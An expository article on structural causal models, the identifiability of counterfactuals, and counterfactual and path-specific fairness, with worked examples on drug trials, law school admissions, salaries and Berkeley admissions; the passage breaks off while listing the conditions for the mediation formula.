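# Counterfactual fairness, counterfactual harm, and what data cannot identify

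## Causal models and the questions data can answer

Counterfactual fairness and counterfactual harm are two standards for judging decisions about people. Both compare what happened to someone with what would have happened to the same person in other circumstances. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been just as likely had the person's protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex that should not unfairly affect the decision, been different. An action does counterfactual harm if the person would have been better off had the agent acted otherwise. Researchers usually define both using structural causal models, a formalism that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed from the mid-1990s. Applying either standard is difficult because two causal models can give the same results for every possible observation and experiment but differ on whether a particular person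 was treated unfairly or harmed.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM) consists of equations that determine each variable from its direct causes and unobserved background factors, and a probability distribution over those factors. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) treat each possible setting of the background factors as one unit of the population, such as a patient or a student. The background factors are the model's only source of chance, so once their values are set, the equations determine every other variable for that individual.

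*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) uses the example of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. An applicant's gender may influence which department they apply to, and both gender and department may influence whether they get in. The department is then a mediator, a variable through which one variable affects another. The model's graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. It shows which variables depend on which, but not the exact form of the equations.

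An intervention, written do(x), sets a variable X to the value x, regardless of what would normally determine it. In the model, this means replacing the equation for X with X = x and leaving the other equations unchanged. The value Y then takes for a given individual is the potential outcome Y_x. If X is a treatment that a patient either gets (1) or does not get (0), each patient has two potential outcomes, Y_0 and Y_1. For a patient who took the treatment, we observe Y_1 but can never observe Y_0. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference (Wang, Richardson and Robins, *Causal Inference*, 2026).

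### Computing a counterfactual

With a complete SCM in hand, the missing outcome is a matter of arithmetic. Take a drug X and recovery Y, where a coin toss decides who gets the drug. There are two independent background factors. A quarter of people have R = 1, which means they recover unaided. Half have S = 1, which means their bodies respond to the drug. The equation for recovery is:

Y = 1 if R = 1, or if X = 1 and S = 1; otherwise Y = 0.

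Suppose a patient took a drug and recovered, and we want to know whether they would have recovered without it. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey of causal generative modelling, sets out Pearl's three-step procedure for such questions.

1. *Infer the background factors.* A treated patient who recovered cannot have both R = 0 and S = 0. That combination covers 3/8 of the population, so 5/8 remains. People with R = 1 make up 2/8 of the population, so the probability that this patient has R = 1 rises from 1/4 to 2/5.
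2. *Change the setting.* Replace the coin toss with X = 0.
3. *Recompute.* With X = 0 the equation reduces to Y = R, so the patient would have recovered anyway with probability 2/5.

Skipping the inference step would have given 1/4, which is the population's recovery rate if nobody took the drug. The answer for this patient is different because their recovery is evidence about R.

### Three kinds of question

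Observational questions are about how variables are associated when no one intervenes. Interventional questions are about what would happen if someone set a variable to a particular value. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened to individuals if circumstances had been different, given what actually happened to them. Pearl calls these three seeing, doing and imagining.

Bareinboim and colleagues use an invented population with a deadly disease to show how much the answers can differ. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant. A drug saves every resistant patient and kills all the others. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors tend to prescribe the drug for high blood pressure, which only resistant people have in this population.

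Hospital records would make the drug look excellent, because 74% of those who took it survived, against 32% of those who did not. A randomised trial would show that it is dangerous, since 25% would survive if everyone took it and 40% if no one did. The counterfactual answers show that the doctors had mostly chosen well. Only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived if they had taken the drug, and roughly nine in ten of the untreated patients who survived would have died if they had taken it.

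All these figures follow from the same set of equations. Without the equations, an analyst can estimate the first pair from records and the second pair from a trial. The analyst can't estimate the last pair from either, because nobody can go back and give the drug to patients who have already lived or died without it.

The causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues prove, makes this general. For almost every SCM, complete observational data leave some interventional questions open, and complete experimental data leave some counterfactual questions open. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models would have zero probability of being an exception. One exception is a model in which Y copies X and has no background factor of its own, so experiments settle every counterfactual. The proof shows that such cases are fragile. It takes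 two kinds of individual who differ in some potential outcome and swaps those outcomes with a small probability, in a way that changes a counterfactual probability but no experimental result.

The theorem allows causal inference from observational data, but it implies that such inference requires some assumption about the causal graph. Analysts often make such assumptions to work out the effect of an intervention without running an experiment.

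### Identifiability and the two coins

A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in every model that fits the stated assumptions and the available data. Whether a quantity is identifiable therefore depends on the assumptions, and a larger sample of the same data cannot make an unidentifiable quantity identifiable. To show that a quantity is not identifiable, it is enough to find two models that satisfy the assumptions and fit the data but give the quantity different values.

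The smallest example for counterfactuals goes back to Pearl, and Bareinboim and colleagues use a version of it. Half the patients, chosen at random, get a treatment, and half of each group recovers. Two models fit these data. In the no-effect model, a hidden fair coin determines whether each patient recovers, regardless of treatment, so Y_0 = Y_1. In the reversal model, the coin determines whether the treatment cures or kills each patient, so Y_0 = 1 − Y_1.

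| Hidden coin | No-effect model: Y_0 | No-effect model: Y_1 | Reversal model: Y_0 | Reversal model: Y_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each column contains one 0 and one 1, so recovery has probability 1/2 in both models, with or without treatment, and no trial of any size can tell the models apart. But they differ on what would have happened without treatment to a patient who took it and died. That patient would still have died in the no-effect model but would have lived in the reversal model. The treatment therefore harms nobody in the no-effect model and half the population in the reversal model, and mixtures of the two models can give any share in between.

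The reversal model describes some situations exactly. Wang and colleagues retell the case of a bet in which you win $10,000 if you correctly predict a coin toss. You guess heads and lose. Your choice of guess makes no difference to your chance of winning, yet you would have won this toss if you had guessed tails. The counterfactual is easy to work out because everyone knows the rules and can see how the coin landed. Someone who saw only a list of guesses and payouts could not rule out that the payouts had nothing to do with the guesses.

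The two models differ in the joint distribution of Y_0 and Y_1. This is a cross-world quantity, meaning it depends on how the same individual would fare under two incompatible settings. Experiments identify the distribution of each outcome across the population, but they do not determine how the two outcomes are paired within a person.

The problem also arises when outcomes are continuous. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, imagines a randomised trial of a drug at doses from 0 to 10, with a continuous health score. Average health at each dose follows a known curve, about 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6, and individual scores follow a bell curve around that average. Alice took dose 4 and scored 5, well below average. In one model, each person's deviation from the average is the same at every dose, and Alice would have scored 6.9 at dose 6.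 In another, the deviation flips sign above dose 5, and she would have scored 12.6. Both models have the same graph and give the same trial results. Modellers so often keep the deviation fixed that an analyst may not notice that this assumption determines Alice's counterfactual score.

### Which counterfactuals are identifiable

The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 2000 that counterfactuals of this kind are metaphysical and that causal analysis should do without them. Shpitser and Pearl (2007), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, answered that some counterfactuals are testable and that one has to take counterfactuals seriously to find out which ones.

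The effect of a treatment on people who did not get it is a good example of a testable one. In the invented hospital, what share of the untreated patients would have survived with the drug? The question looks hopeless, since none of them took it. But the survivors under universal treatment must consist of treated patients who did survive and untreated patients who would have:

P(Y_1 = 1) = P(X = 1, Y = 1) + P(X = 0) × P(Y_1 = 1 given X = 0)

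The trial gives 0.25 for the left side. The records give 0.215 for the share of patients who were treated and survived, and 0.71 for the share who were untreated. The only remaining unknown is the proportion of the untreated who would have survived with the drug. Solving for it gives about 5%, compared with the 32% who survived without the drug. This calculation doesn't require the structural equations, and it works for any treatment with two values. With three doses, the equation would have two unknowns, and the missing information would have to come from the graph.

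Shpitser and Pearl gave an algorithm for analysts who know the graph and have the results of every possible experiment. It takes any counterfactual probability and either returns a formula in terms of experimental results or fails. They also proved the algorithm complete, meaning that when it fails, no other method could succeed on the same assumptions. Roughly, it fails when a counterfactual involves two conflicting values of one variable and both affect variables that share background factors. The simplest case is the joint distribution of Y_0 and Y_1, which both depend on the same person's background factors. Whenever X is a direct cause of Y, the graph and the experiments together do not identify this distribution.

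Shpitser and Pearl note that every counterfactual is identifiable in linear models, so none is metaphysical if one can justify the strong assumption of linearity. That justification would have to come from outside the data, because Alice's two models show that the same trial data can fit both deviations that carry over between doses and deviations that flip. De Lara calls the remaining choice between models arbitrary. This seems too strong for the coin bet, where the rules are public. It is closer to the truth for a patient's response to a drug, and closer still for the career an applicant would have had as a member of the other sex.

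Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, describe experiments that sample directly from some counterfactual distributions. In one of their examples, auditors suspect that an automated speeding-ticket system penalises certain car colours. They recolour cars in the video footage, so that the system processes a blue car as red, with its speed unchanged. This isolates the direct influence of colour on the ticket, which ordinary randomised trials would not identify in this example. However, an individual can go through any given causal process only once. For example, the same patient cannot both take and not take a drug. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, prove that counterfactuals that no such experiment can sample directly also cannot be identified exactly from the experiments' data, unless one assumes something about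 the form of the model's equations.

### Three sources of uncertainty

An analyst can be ignorant of a causal model in three ways that call for different remedies.

**Graph uncertainty** is not knowing which variables cause which. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models, X → Z → Y and Y → Z → X. If each later variable copies the one before it with a 10% error rate, the two models produce identical records. But setting X to 1 raises the probability that Y equals 1 to 0.82 in the first model and leaves that probability at 0.5 in the second.

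**Hidden confounding** occurs when two variables in the model share an unmeasured common cause. In the invented hospital, resistance raises both the chance of getting the drug and the chance of surviving. An analyst could correct for this using the blood-pressure records, but without them would recommend a lethal drug.

**Mechanism uncertainty** is not knowing which structural equations hold, even when the graph and the results of all interventions are known. The two coin models differ only in their structural equations. Tian and Pearl (2000) make the same distinction in *Probabilities of Causation*. They note that even without confounding, the probability that one event caused another depends on the functional relationship between them.

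Randomised experiments can remove graph uncertainty and hidden confounding. When a random device assigns X, nothing else in the system influences X, so any difference in Y between the groups is an effect of X. Working out a whole graph may take experiments on several variables, and nobody can assign some variables, such as race. These are practical obstacles, and experimenters can sometimes get around them, as the auditors did with the video footage. Mechanism uncertainty would remain even without these obstacles. A perfect trial on the entire human population would establish that the recovery rate is one half with the treatment and one half without it, but not whether the treatment had ever affected anyone.

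## Counterfactual fairness and why data do not settle it

Lenders, insurers and courts use algorithms to predict whether someone will repay a loan, crash a car or commit another crime. The algorithms learn from past records, and if those records reflect discrimination, the predictions will too. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness as a standard for these algorithms in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). Whether an algorithm meets this standard usually depends on structural equations that no data can verify.

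### The motive and the definition

Withholding race from an algorithm can bias its predictions against a racial group. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer wants to predict accident rates. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone will overcharge them.

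Write X for race, W for the preference for red cars, U for aggressiveness and Y for the accident rate, and suppose the relationships are linear:

W = αX + βU
Y = γU

If the insurer fits a regression on W alone, the prediction is a multiple of W and therefore varies with race. If it uses both W and X, the regression gives (γ/β)(W − αX), which equals γU. The insurer has to know a driver's race to subtract the influence of race on car colour.

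Another approach is to compare error rates between groups. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates whether an offender will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica showed that COMPAS violated equalised odds, the requirement that people with the same actual outcome have the same chance of each prediction whatever their race. The company behind COMPAS replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score implied the same risk of reoffending for each race. When reoffending rates differ between groups, no predictor can meet both criteria except in special cases, such as when it makes no errors.

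Kusner and colleagues object that criteria of this kind treat the recorded outcome as accurate. Arrest records, for example, depend partly on where the police patrol. If race unfairly influences who has an arrest record, a predictor that matches the records well will reproduce the unfairness. They therefore want a criterion that accounts for how the data came about.

Let X be the protected attribute, W the person's other recorded features and Ŷ the prediction. The predictor is counterfactually fair if

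P(Ŷ_x = y | X = x, W = w) = P(Ŷ_x′ = y | X = x, W = w)

for every prediction y, every set of features w, and all values x and x′ of the attribute. Both sides of the equation describe the same people, namely those with attribute x and features w. The left side gives the distribution of their actual predictions, and the right side gives the distribution they would have had with attribute x′.

The condition W = w serves as evidence about a person's background factors, as in the first step of Pearl's procedure. It does not hold the features fixed, so when the attribute changes, the features it affects change too. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) instead describes the question as what would happen if someone's race were different "while holding all the other attributes unchanged". That would test only for direct discrimination.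 If an applicant's race had lowered her exam score, the 2017 definition would compare her with a version of herself who scored higher.

A weaker criterion would require only that the overall distribution of predictions be the same whether everyone had attribute x or everyone had attribute x′. Kusner and colleagues rejected this because strong discrimination against half the population could cancel equally strong discrimination in favour of the other half. The reversal model of the two coins has this structure if X stands for sex and Y for a hiring decision.

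### Predicting success in law school

Kusner and colleagues illustrate the definition with a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. A school wants to predict applicants' first-year average grade from their earlier grade-point average (GPA) and their score on the entrance exam (LSAT). It does not want race or sex to bias the predictions. The paper describes three levels of increasingly strong assumptions.

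**Level 1** uses only recorded features that the protected attribute does not affect. The analyst needs to know which features these are but nothing about the equations, because the predictor is fair whatever the equations are. Level 1 did not help with the law school data because Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex influenced every score in the survey.

**Level 2** adds hidden variables. Here the hidden variable is each student's knowledge, K, which is assumed to be independent of race and sex. In the model, K, race, sex and chance all influence GPA, LSAT scores and first-year grades. Given a student's record, the model infers a probability distribution for K, and the predictor uses only K.

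**Level 3** assumes that race and sex each add a fixed amount to a score, and that everything else about the student goes into an error term:

GPA = constant + race effect + sex effect + error

The equation for LSAT has the same form. The analyst can calculate a student's error terms by subtracting the fitted average for the student's race and sex from each score, and the predictor uses these error terms.

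| Predictor | Inputs | Prediction error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Level 3 | Error terms of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Level 2 | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The two fair predictors had errors about 5% and 6% larger than those of the predictor that used everything. To check the fairness of the full and unaware predictors, Kusner and colleagues took the Level 2 model as true, changed students' race or sex within it and generated new scores. Both predictors gave different results when race changed but nearly the same results when sex changed, because sex had little effect on scores in the fitted model.

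This experiment measures fairness within an assumed model, so it does not show that either fair predictor would treat real students fairly. Race multiplies a student's expected LSAT score in the Level 2 model but adds a constant to it in the Level 3 model, so a predictor that is exactly fair in one model will generally be somewhat unfair in the other. Data could help to choose between these two models, since they imply different spreads of scores within each group, but not between models that imply the same distribution of scores within each group and differ only in a student's counterfactual scores.

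### Fair to each person or fair on average

Plečko and Bareinboim point out that the definition has two possible readings. On the individual reading, the prediction must be the same under both attribute values for every individual, that is, for every setting u of the background factors:

Ŷ_x(u) = Ŷ_x′(u)

On the average reading, the two distributions only have to match among people who share the same attribute and features. For a yes-or-no prediction, the difference between the two sides of the 2017 formula is

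Σ_u [Ŷ_x(u) − Ŷ_x′(u)] P(u | x, w)

The individual reading requires every term in brackets to be zero, but the average reading lets one person's gain offset another's loss as long as the weighted sum is zero.

Suppose two women send in identical CVs, and a manager hires one because of unrecorded impressions from the interviews. If both had been men, the manager would have hired the other one. The decisions pass on the average reading, since one of the two gets the job in either case, but fail on the individual reading, because each applicant would have had the opposite result as a man.

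Silva (2024), who co-wrote the 2017 paper, replied to this criticism in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. He says that its definition meant equality of distributions, and that the two readings differ only in "essentially useless scenarios". That last claim is reasonable for most predictors that an analyst builds. If the prediction is a fixed function of X and W, everyone with the same attribute and features gets the same prediction. For the distributions to match, all these people must also get that prediction in the counterfactual case, so the average reading implies the individual one. The readings can differ when something unrecorded influences the decision, as with the manager's impressions, so the distinction matters more for auditing human decisions than for designing an algorithm.

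### Two models of the same salaries

Neither reading is identifiable if the attribute affects recorded features that in turn affect the decision. Plečko and Bareinboim prove this for observational data, and the result holds even if the analyst knows the full graph and there is no hidden confounding. The only exceptions are trivial cases where the graph lacks the pathways through which the attribute could have an effect.

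Their example is a company that sets salaries. X is an employee's sex, 0 for women and 1 for men, with equal numbers of each. W is job performance and Y is salary, both on arbitrary scales. Two models describe how performance arises:

Model 1: W = −X + U_W
Model 2: W = −X + (−1)^X U_W

In both models, salary is

Y = X + W + U_Y

The background factors U_W and U_Y are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

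In both models, women's performance averages 0 and men's averages −1, and the company pays men 1 more than women for the same performance. In Model 1, U_W adds the same amount to a person's performance whether they are a woman or a man, but in Model 2 it has opposite effects in the two sexes. So in Model 2, a woman who performs above the average for women would have performed equally far below the average for men if she had been a man.

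Records cannot distinguish the models, because a bell curve around zero is symmetric and −U_W has the same distribution as U_W. Experiments cannot distinguish them either:

- If an experimenter sets everyone's sex to x, performance follows a bell curve around −x in both models, and the same salary equation then applies.
- If an experimenter sets performance to w, salary is X + w + U_Y in both models. Setting sex as well only replaces X with a constant.
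- Setting salary changes neither sex nor performance.

Now take a man whose performance is 1, which is 2 above the average for men. What would he have earned as a woman?

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| U_W, inferred from X = 1 and W = 1 | 2 | −2 |
| His performance as a woman | 2 | −2 |
| His actual salary | 2 + U_Y | 2 + U_Y |
| His salary as a woman | 2 + U_Y | −2 + U_Y |
| Difference | 0 | 4 |

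In Model 1, sex makes no difference to his salary or any other employee's, so the salaries are counterfactually fair. In Model 2, he earns 4 more than he would have as a woman, which is nearly three times the standard deviation of salaries within each sex. A man whose performance was 2 below the male average would have earned 4 more as a woman.

Plečko and Bareinboim make a separate criticism using Model 1, in which the company pays women less than men for the same performance. The salaries still count as fair because women's better performance makes up the difference. Detecting the unequal pay requires separating the direct influence of sex on salary from its influence through performance.

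Silva objects to the whole example because, he says, a salary is not a prediction. He argues that counterfactual fairness constrains predictors that someone is designing, and that diagnosing existing outcomes was at most a minor part of its purpose. In Model 1, the designer would base predictions on U_W, which equals W + X. But this predictor has the same problem as the salaries. It gives the man with performance 1 a prediction of 2. Had he been a woman, his prediction would still have been 2 in Model 1, but −2 in Model 2, so a designer who does not know which model is true does not know whether W + X is fair.

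Silva agrees that the data do not settle this, and gives a more general example. Applied to the salaries, it gives each person two potential performances, W_0 as a woman and W_1 as a man, with correlation ρ across the population. Model 1 is the case ρ = 1 and Model 2 is the case ρ = −1. ρ cannot be identified from data. If the two performances are jointly normal, the man with performance 1 earns on average 2(1 − ρ) more than he would have earned as a woman.

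The difficulty remains even if Model 2 is implausible. A man might owe part of his success at work to a mentor he would not have met as a woman, while another part would have been the same. If ρ were 0.5, the expected difference would be 1. The salaries are counterfactually fair only if ρ is exactly 1.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, tried to reduce counterfactual fairness to demographic parity, which anyone can check from records. Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in each group. They argued that every counterfactually fair predictor has this property, and that every predictor with this property is counterfactually fair after a trivial modification.

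The predictor W + X is a counterexample to the first claim because it has the same distribution for women and men in both models but is fair only in Model 1. Silva attributes the mistake to confusing a mathematical construct with a real cause. An analyst can always calculate a quantity like W + X that is statistically independent of sex, but it doesn't follow that a particular man would have had the same value if he had been a woman.

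### What causes the problem

The 2017 definition conditions on features that the attribute affects. Applying it means selecting men by their performance and then determining how the same people would have performed as women. This depends on the joint distribution of W_0 and W_1, which is a cross-world quantity.

Averages over a whole group do not depend on this joint distribution. Sex is unrelated to the background factors in this example, so if the men at the company had been women, they would have earned on average what the women earn. The average difference is 0 in both models, though in Model 2 large individual gains and losses cancel out.

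The same reasoning works within groups of people who share features that the attribute does not affect, such as age. Call these features Z. If they include every common cause of X and the other variables, then

P(Y_x′ = y | X = x, Z = z) = P(Y = y | X = x′, Z = z)

The right side contains only observed quantities. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that, under these assumptions about the graph, analysts can identify the average effect of the attribute on the whole population, on everyone with a given attribute value, and on everyone with given values of Z. Apart from the trivial exceptions, analysts cannot identify the average effect on a group defined partly by a mediator or the outcome.

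A predictor that is fair at every level of performance is also fair on average across levels. If there is no confounding, a difference between the group averages therefore shows that the predictor is not counterfactually fair. Silva accepts this part of Rosenblatt and Witter's argument, that fair predictors satisfy demographic parity in a graph as simple as this one. But equal averages do not show that a predictor is fair, since the salaries have equal averages in both models.

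People who suspect discrimination usually want to know about their own case, which they would describe by their grades, work history or exam scores. Race and sex are fixed so early in life that they could have affected all of these, and almost any other recorded feature. Age is an exception, but knowing the average effect of race on 30-year-olds does little to help one 30-year-old work out whether a lender treated her fairly.

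Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) explain in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* that when a fairness measure is not identifiable, one alternative is to supply the whole causal model.

### Supplying the model

Kusner and colleagues chose this alternative knowingly. Their algorithm requires the user to provide a causal model. They write that structural equations are in general unfalsifiable, even with data from interventions on every variable, and that the untestable parts of a model are conjectures.

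Loftus and colleagues defend the approach by arguing that attempts to correct for bias often rely on causal assumptions anyway. In 1973, Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women, but individual departments admitted men and women at about the same rate. Someone who concludes that admissions were fair has assumed that it is acceptable for gender to influence which department people apply to. Writing down a model makes such assumptions explicit, so others can criticise them. Researchers may also find a way to measure a hidden variable such as knowledge, and discover that the model was wrong.

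This is a good reason to state one's assumptions, but stating them does not settle disagreements about them. Supporters of Model 1 and Model 2 could publish their equations in full and agree on the result of every possible experiment, yet still disagree about whether the man with performance 1 owes any of his salary to his sex.

Measuring hidden variables can narrow the disagreement. Suppose sex does not affect the results of a new aptitude test, and aptitude raises performance equally in women and men. If aptitude accounts for 1.8 of the 2 points by which the man exceeds the male average, only the remaining 0.2 could have been different in the way Model 2 describes if he had been a woman. The expected difference in salary would then lie between 0 and 0.4, instead of between 0 and 4. It would be hard to find a test whose results everyone accepted as unaffected by race. Kusner and colleagues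 could not use Level 1 for much the same reason.

Plečko and Bareinboim reply that the assumptions behind a full model are "orders of magnitude stronger" than those behind a graph. To draw the graph for the salary example, an analyst has to decide whether sex affects performance and whether each affects salary. To write the equations, the analyst has to say how each employee's performance and salary would have changed. Plečko and Bareinboim say this would require reading decision-makers' minds or accessing companies' internal systems.

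That objection is strong when an outsider audits an employer, but weaker when a law school builds its own predictor, because the school knows exactly how the predictor uses each score. The school would still need to know what scores each applicant would have had as a member of another race.

An example from the philosopher Lily Hu shows how hard it is to agree on the right counterfactual. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023), a post by Jessica on a statistics blog, quotes it at length. Jamal is a Black high-school student with a GPA of 3.7, and an auditor wants to compare him with Greg, the white student he would have been. Greg might have the same GPA at the same school. He might have a GPA of 3.9, if the auditor adjusts for the average gap between Black and white students there. Or he might attend a different school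 nearby and have a GPA of 3.82, if the auditor adjusts for the national gap. Hu asks which Greg determines whether Jamal has been treated fairly.

Choosing between these versions means deciding which effects of race to include. An auditor who had made that choice would still face the problem in the salary example. Both adjustments add an average gap to Jamal's GPA, which assumes that his deviation from the average would have carried over, as Alice's did in the first model of her health score. The Level 3 law school model relies on the same assumption for every student. The survey gives good estimates of the averages for the larger groups, but no information about whether students' deviations from those averages would have carried over.

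## Path-specific fairness and the assumptions it adds

Counterfactual fairness treats every effect of a protected attribute as unfair, which is too strict for some decisions. Women who applied to Berkeley in 1973 tended to choose departments that rejected most of their applicants, and many people would not blame the admissions committees for that. Path-specific fairness requires only that the protected attribute not affect the decision along the causal paths judged unfair. To apply it, an analyst has to split the attribute's effect by path, and the usual method relies on an assumption about how the same person would fare in two incompatible worlds.

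### Fair and unfair paths

At Berkeley, the direct path runs from sex to admission, and the indirect path runs through department choice. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, regard the effect through department choice as fair. Counterfactual fairness does not allow this exception. In a graph this simple, it requires equal admission rates overall, so Berkeley would violate it by admitting a larger share of men even if every department had ignored sex.

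Anti-discrimination law makes a similar distinction. Plečko and Bareinboim describe two doctrines found in both the US and the EU. Disparate treatment prohibits using the protected attribute in a decision. Disparate impact covers neutral-looking practices that disadvantage a group, but allows those that a business needs.

Which paths are unfair is a moral or legal question, and the answer depends on the decision being made. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) gives the example of a strength test, which may be a reasonable requirement for construction workers but not for accountants. One could also dispute whether the department path at Berkeley is fair, since a university that offers few places in the subjects women prefer arguably shares responsibility for the result.

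### Natural direct and indirect effects

Let X be an applicant's sex (x0 for women, x1 for men), W the department and Y the decision, with Y = 1 for admission. W_{x0} is the department a person would choose as a woman. The nested outcome Y_{x1, W_{x0}} is the decision they would get if the committee treated them as a man but they applied where they would have applied as a woman. Two effects follow from this idea:

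Natural direct effect = P(Y_{x1, W_{x0}} = 1) − P(Y_{x0} = 1)

Natural indirect effect = P(Y_{x0, W_{x1}} = 1) − P(Y_{x0} = 1)

The direct effect changes how the committee treats people and leaves their department choices alone. The indirect effect does the reverse.

Take an invented university with two departments:

| Department | Share of women applying there | Share of men applying there | Women admitted | Men admitted |
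|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 75% | 60% | 70% |
| Hard | 75% | 25% | 20% | 30% |

Overall, the university admits 30% of women and 60% of men. If women kept their department choices but had the men's admission rates, 40% would get in (0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30%), so the direct effect is 10 percentage points. If women had the men's department choices but kept their own admission rates, 50% would get in, so the indirect effect is 20 percentage points.

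The two effects add up to the gap here because men have the same 10-point advantage in both departments. They might not if the advantage differed between departments. Nabi and Shpitser define the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect, so their two effects always add up to the total.

The 40% figure comes from Pearl's mediation formula:

P(Y_{x1, W_{x0}} = 1) = Σ_w P(Y = 1 | X = x1, W = w) × P(W = w | X = x0)

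The formula weights men's admission rates by women's department choices. This assumes that, if treated as men, the women who applied to a department would have got in at the same rate as the men who applied there.

### Which people and which paths

*PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that most causal fairness criteria differ only in which causal paths they include and which people they apply to. Counterfactual fairness includes all paths and applies to people with a given attribute and features, while the path-specific versions include fewer paths and apply to various groups.

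Nabi and Shpitser measure the average effect along the unfair paths in the whole population, and fit a predictor while keeping this effect within chosen limits. Because the effect is an average, gains for some people can cancel out losses for others. In one experiment, they used the COMPAS data to predict reoffending, treating the path from race through prior convictions as fair and the direct path as unfair. Without the constraint, the direct effect of being Black rather than white multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. Keeping this factor between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, whereas leaving race out of the model lowered it to 64.0%.

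Chiappa and Gillam want a decision to be fair to each individual, meaning that a person gets the decision they would have got if their protected attribute had been different along the unfair paths only. Suppose being a woman unfairly lowers a test score by 5 points. Their method calculates how far a woman's score is from the average the model predicts for someone like her, keeps that deviation and adds back the 5 points. Nabi and Shpitser's method would instead average over possible scores, which discards information about the individual.

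Chiappa and Gillam tested both approaches on census records, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. They treated the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status as unfair. Nabi and Shpitser's method was 72% accurate, compared with 82% with no constraint. Chiappa and Gillam's method reached about 80% during training but later fell to 74%, no better than a trivial classifier.

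These figures measure agreement with the records, not fairness. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) points out that the census experiments in this line of work do not meet the conditions that would guarantee that the path-specific effects are identifiable. Keeping a person's deviation also relies on the assumption behind the Level 3 law school model, that the deviation would have been the same if the person had been of the other sex. The correction does not need that assumption if only the direct path is unfair. In a college admissions example from *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019), the analyst changes a rejected woman's sex in the admission equation and leaves her department and qualifications unchanged.

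**Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making***, set out to explain an observed gap between two groups, including any part that the attribute did not cause. They imagine a company that hires people solely for their education, in a society where educated people are less religious. In their simulated data the company hires every non-believer and no believers. The total, natural direct and natural indirect effects of religion are all within about 0.02 of zero, because religion has no influence on hiring. Zhang and Bareinboim split the gap P(Y = 1 | x1) − P(Y = 1 | x0) into three parts:

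- Spurious: P(Y_{x0} = 1 | x1) − P(Y = 1 | x0)
- Indirect: P(Y_{x0, W_{x1}} = 1 | x1) − P(Y_{x0} = 1 | x1)
- Direct: P(Y = 1 | x1) − P(Y_{x0, W_{x1}} = 1 | x1)

The intermediate terms cancel when the parts are added, so the split is correct in every SCM. The spurious part accounts for the company's whole gap. But the split between the direct and indirect parts depends on a nested outcome, as it does in the other two versions.

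### Two worlds in one outcome

Y_{x1, W_{x0}} is the committee's decision about an applicant who is a woman (x0) when choosing a department and a man (x1) when the committee decides. An experiment that sets the applicant's sex, X, to x1 also changes the department, W, to W_{x1}, the one the applicant would choose as a man. An experimenter could set both X and W, but would have to know which department each applicant would have chosen as a woman.

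A small example shows what can go wrong. V and R are independent fair coins, and X is randomised.

- If X = 1, then W = R, and Y = 1 exactly when W = V.
- If X = 0, then Y = 0. In Model A, W = V. In Model B, W = 1 − V.

V can represent the department that suits an applicant. The university rejects all women. Men choose a department at random and get in only if it suits them. In Model A, women always choose the department that suits them, and in Model B they always choose the other one.

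No intervention on these variables can tell the models apart:

- Setting X = 1 sends half the applicants to each department, and half of those in each department get in.
- Setting X = 0 also sends half to each department, and nobody gets in.
- Setting both X and W gives an admission rate of one half if X = 1 and zero if X = 0.

The observational data agree too, since X is randomised. Yet the nested outcome is different for every applicant:

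| V | R | Y_1 | A: W_0 | A: Y_{1, W_0} | B: W_0 | B: Y_{1, W_0} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The natural direct effect is 1 in Model A and 0 in Model B. If the committee had treated women as if they were men, every woman in Model A would have got into the department she chose, and no woman in Model B would have. The mediation formula gives ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½, which is wrong in both models. It would be right if women also chose at random.

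### When the mediation formula is valid

Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, set out four conditions that together make the formula valid:

1. W_x is independent of X.
2. Y_{x,w} is independent of X.
3. Among people with X = x, Y_{x,w} is independent of W_x.
4. Y_{x1,w} is independent of W_{x0}, for every w.

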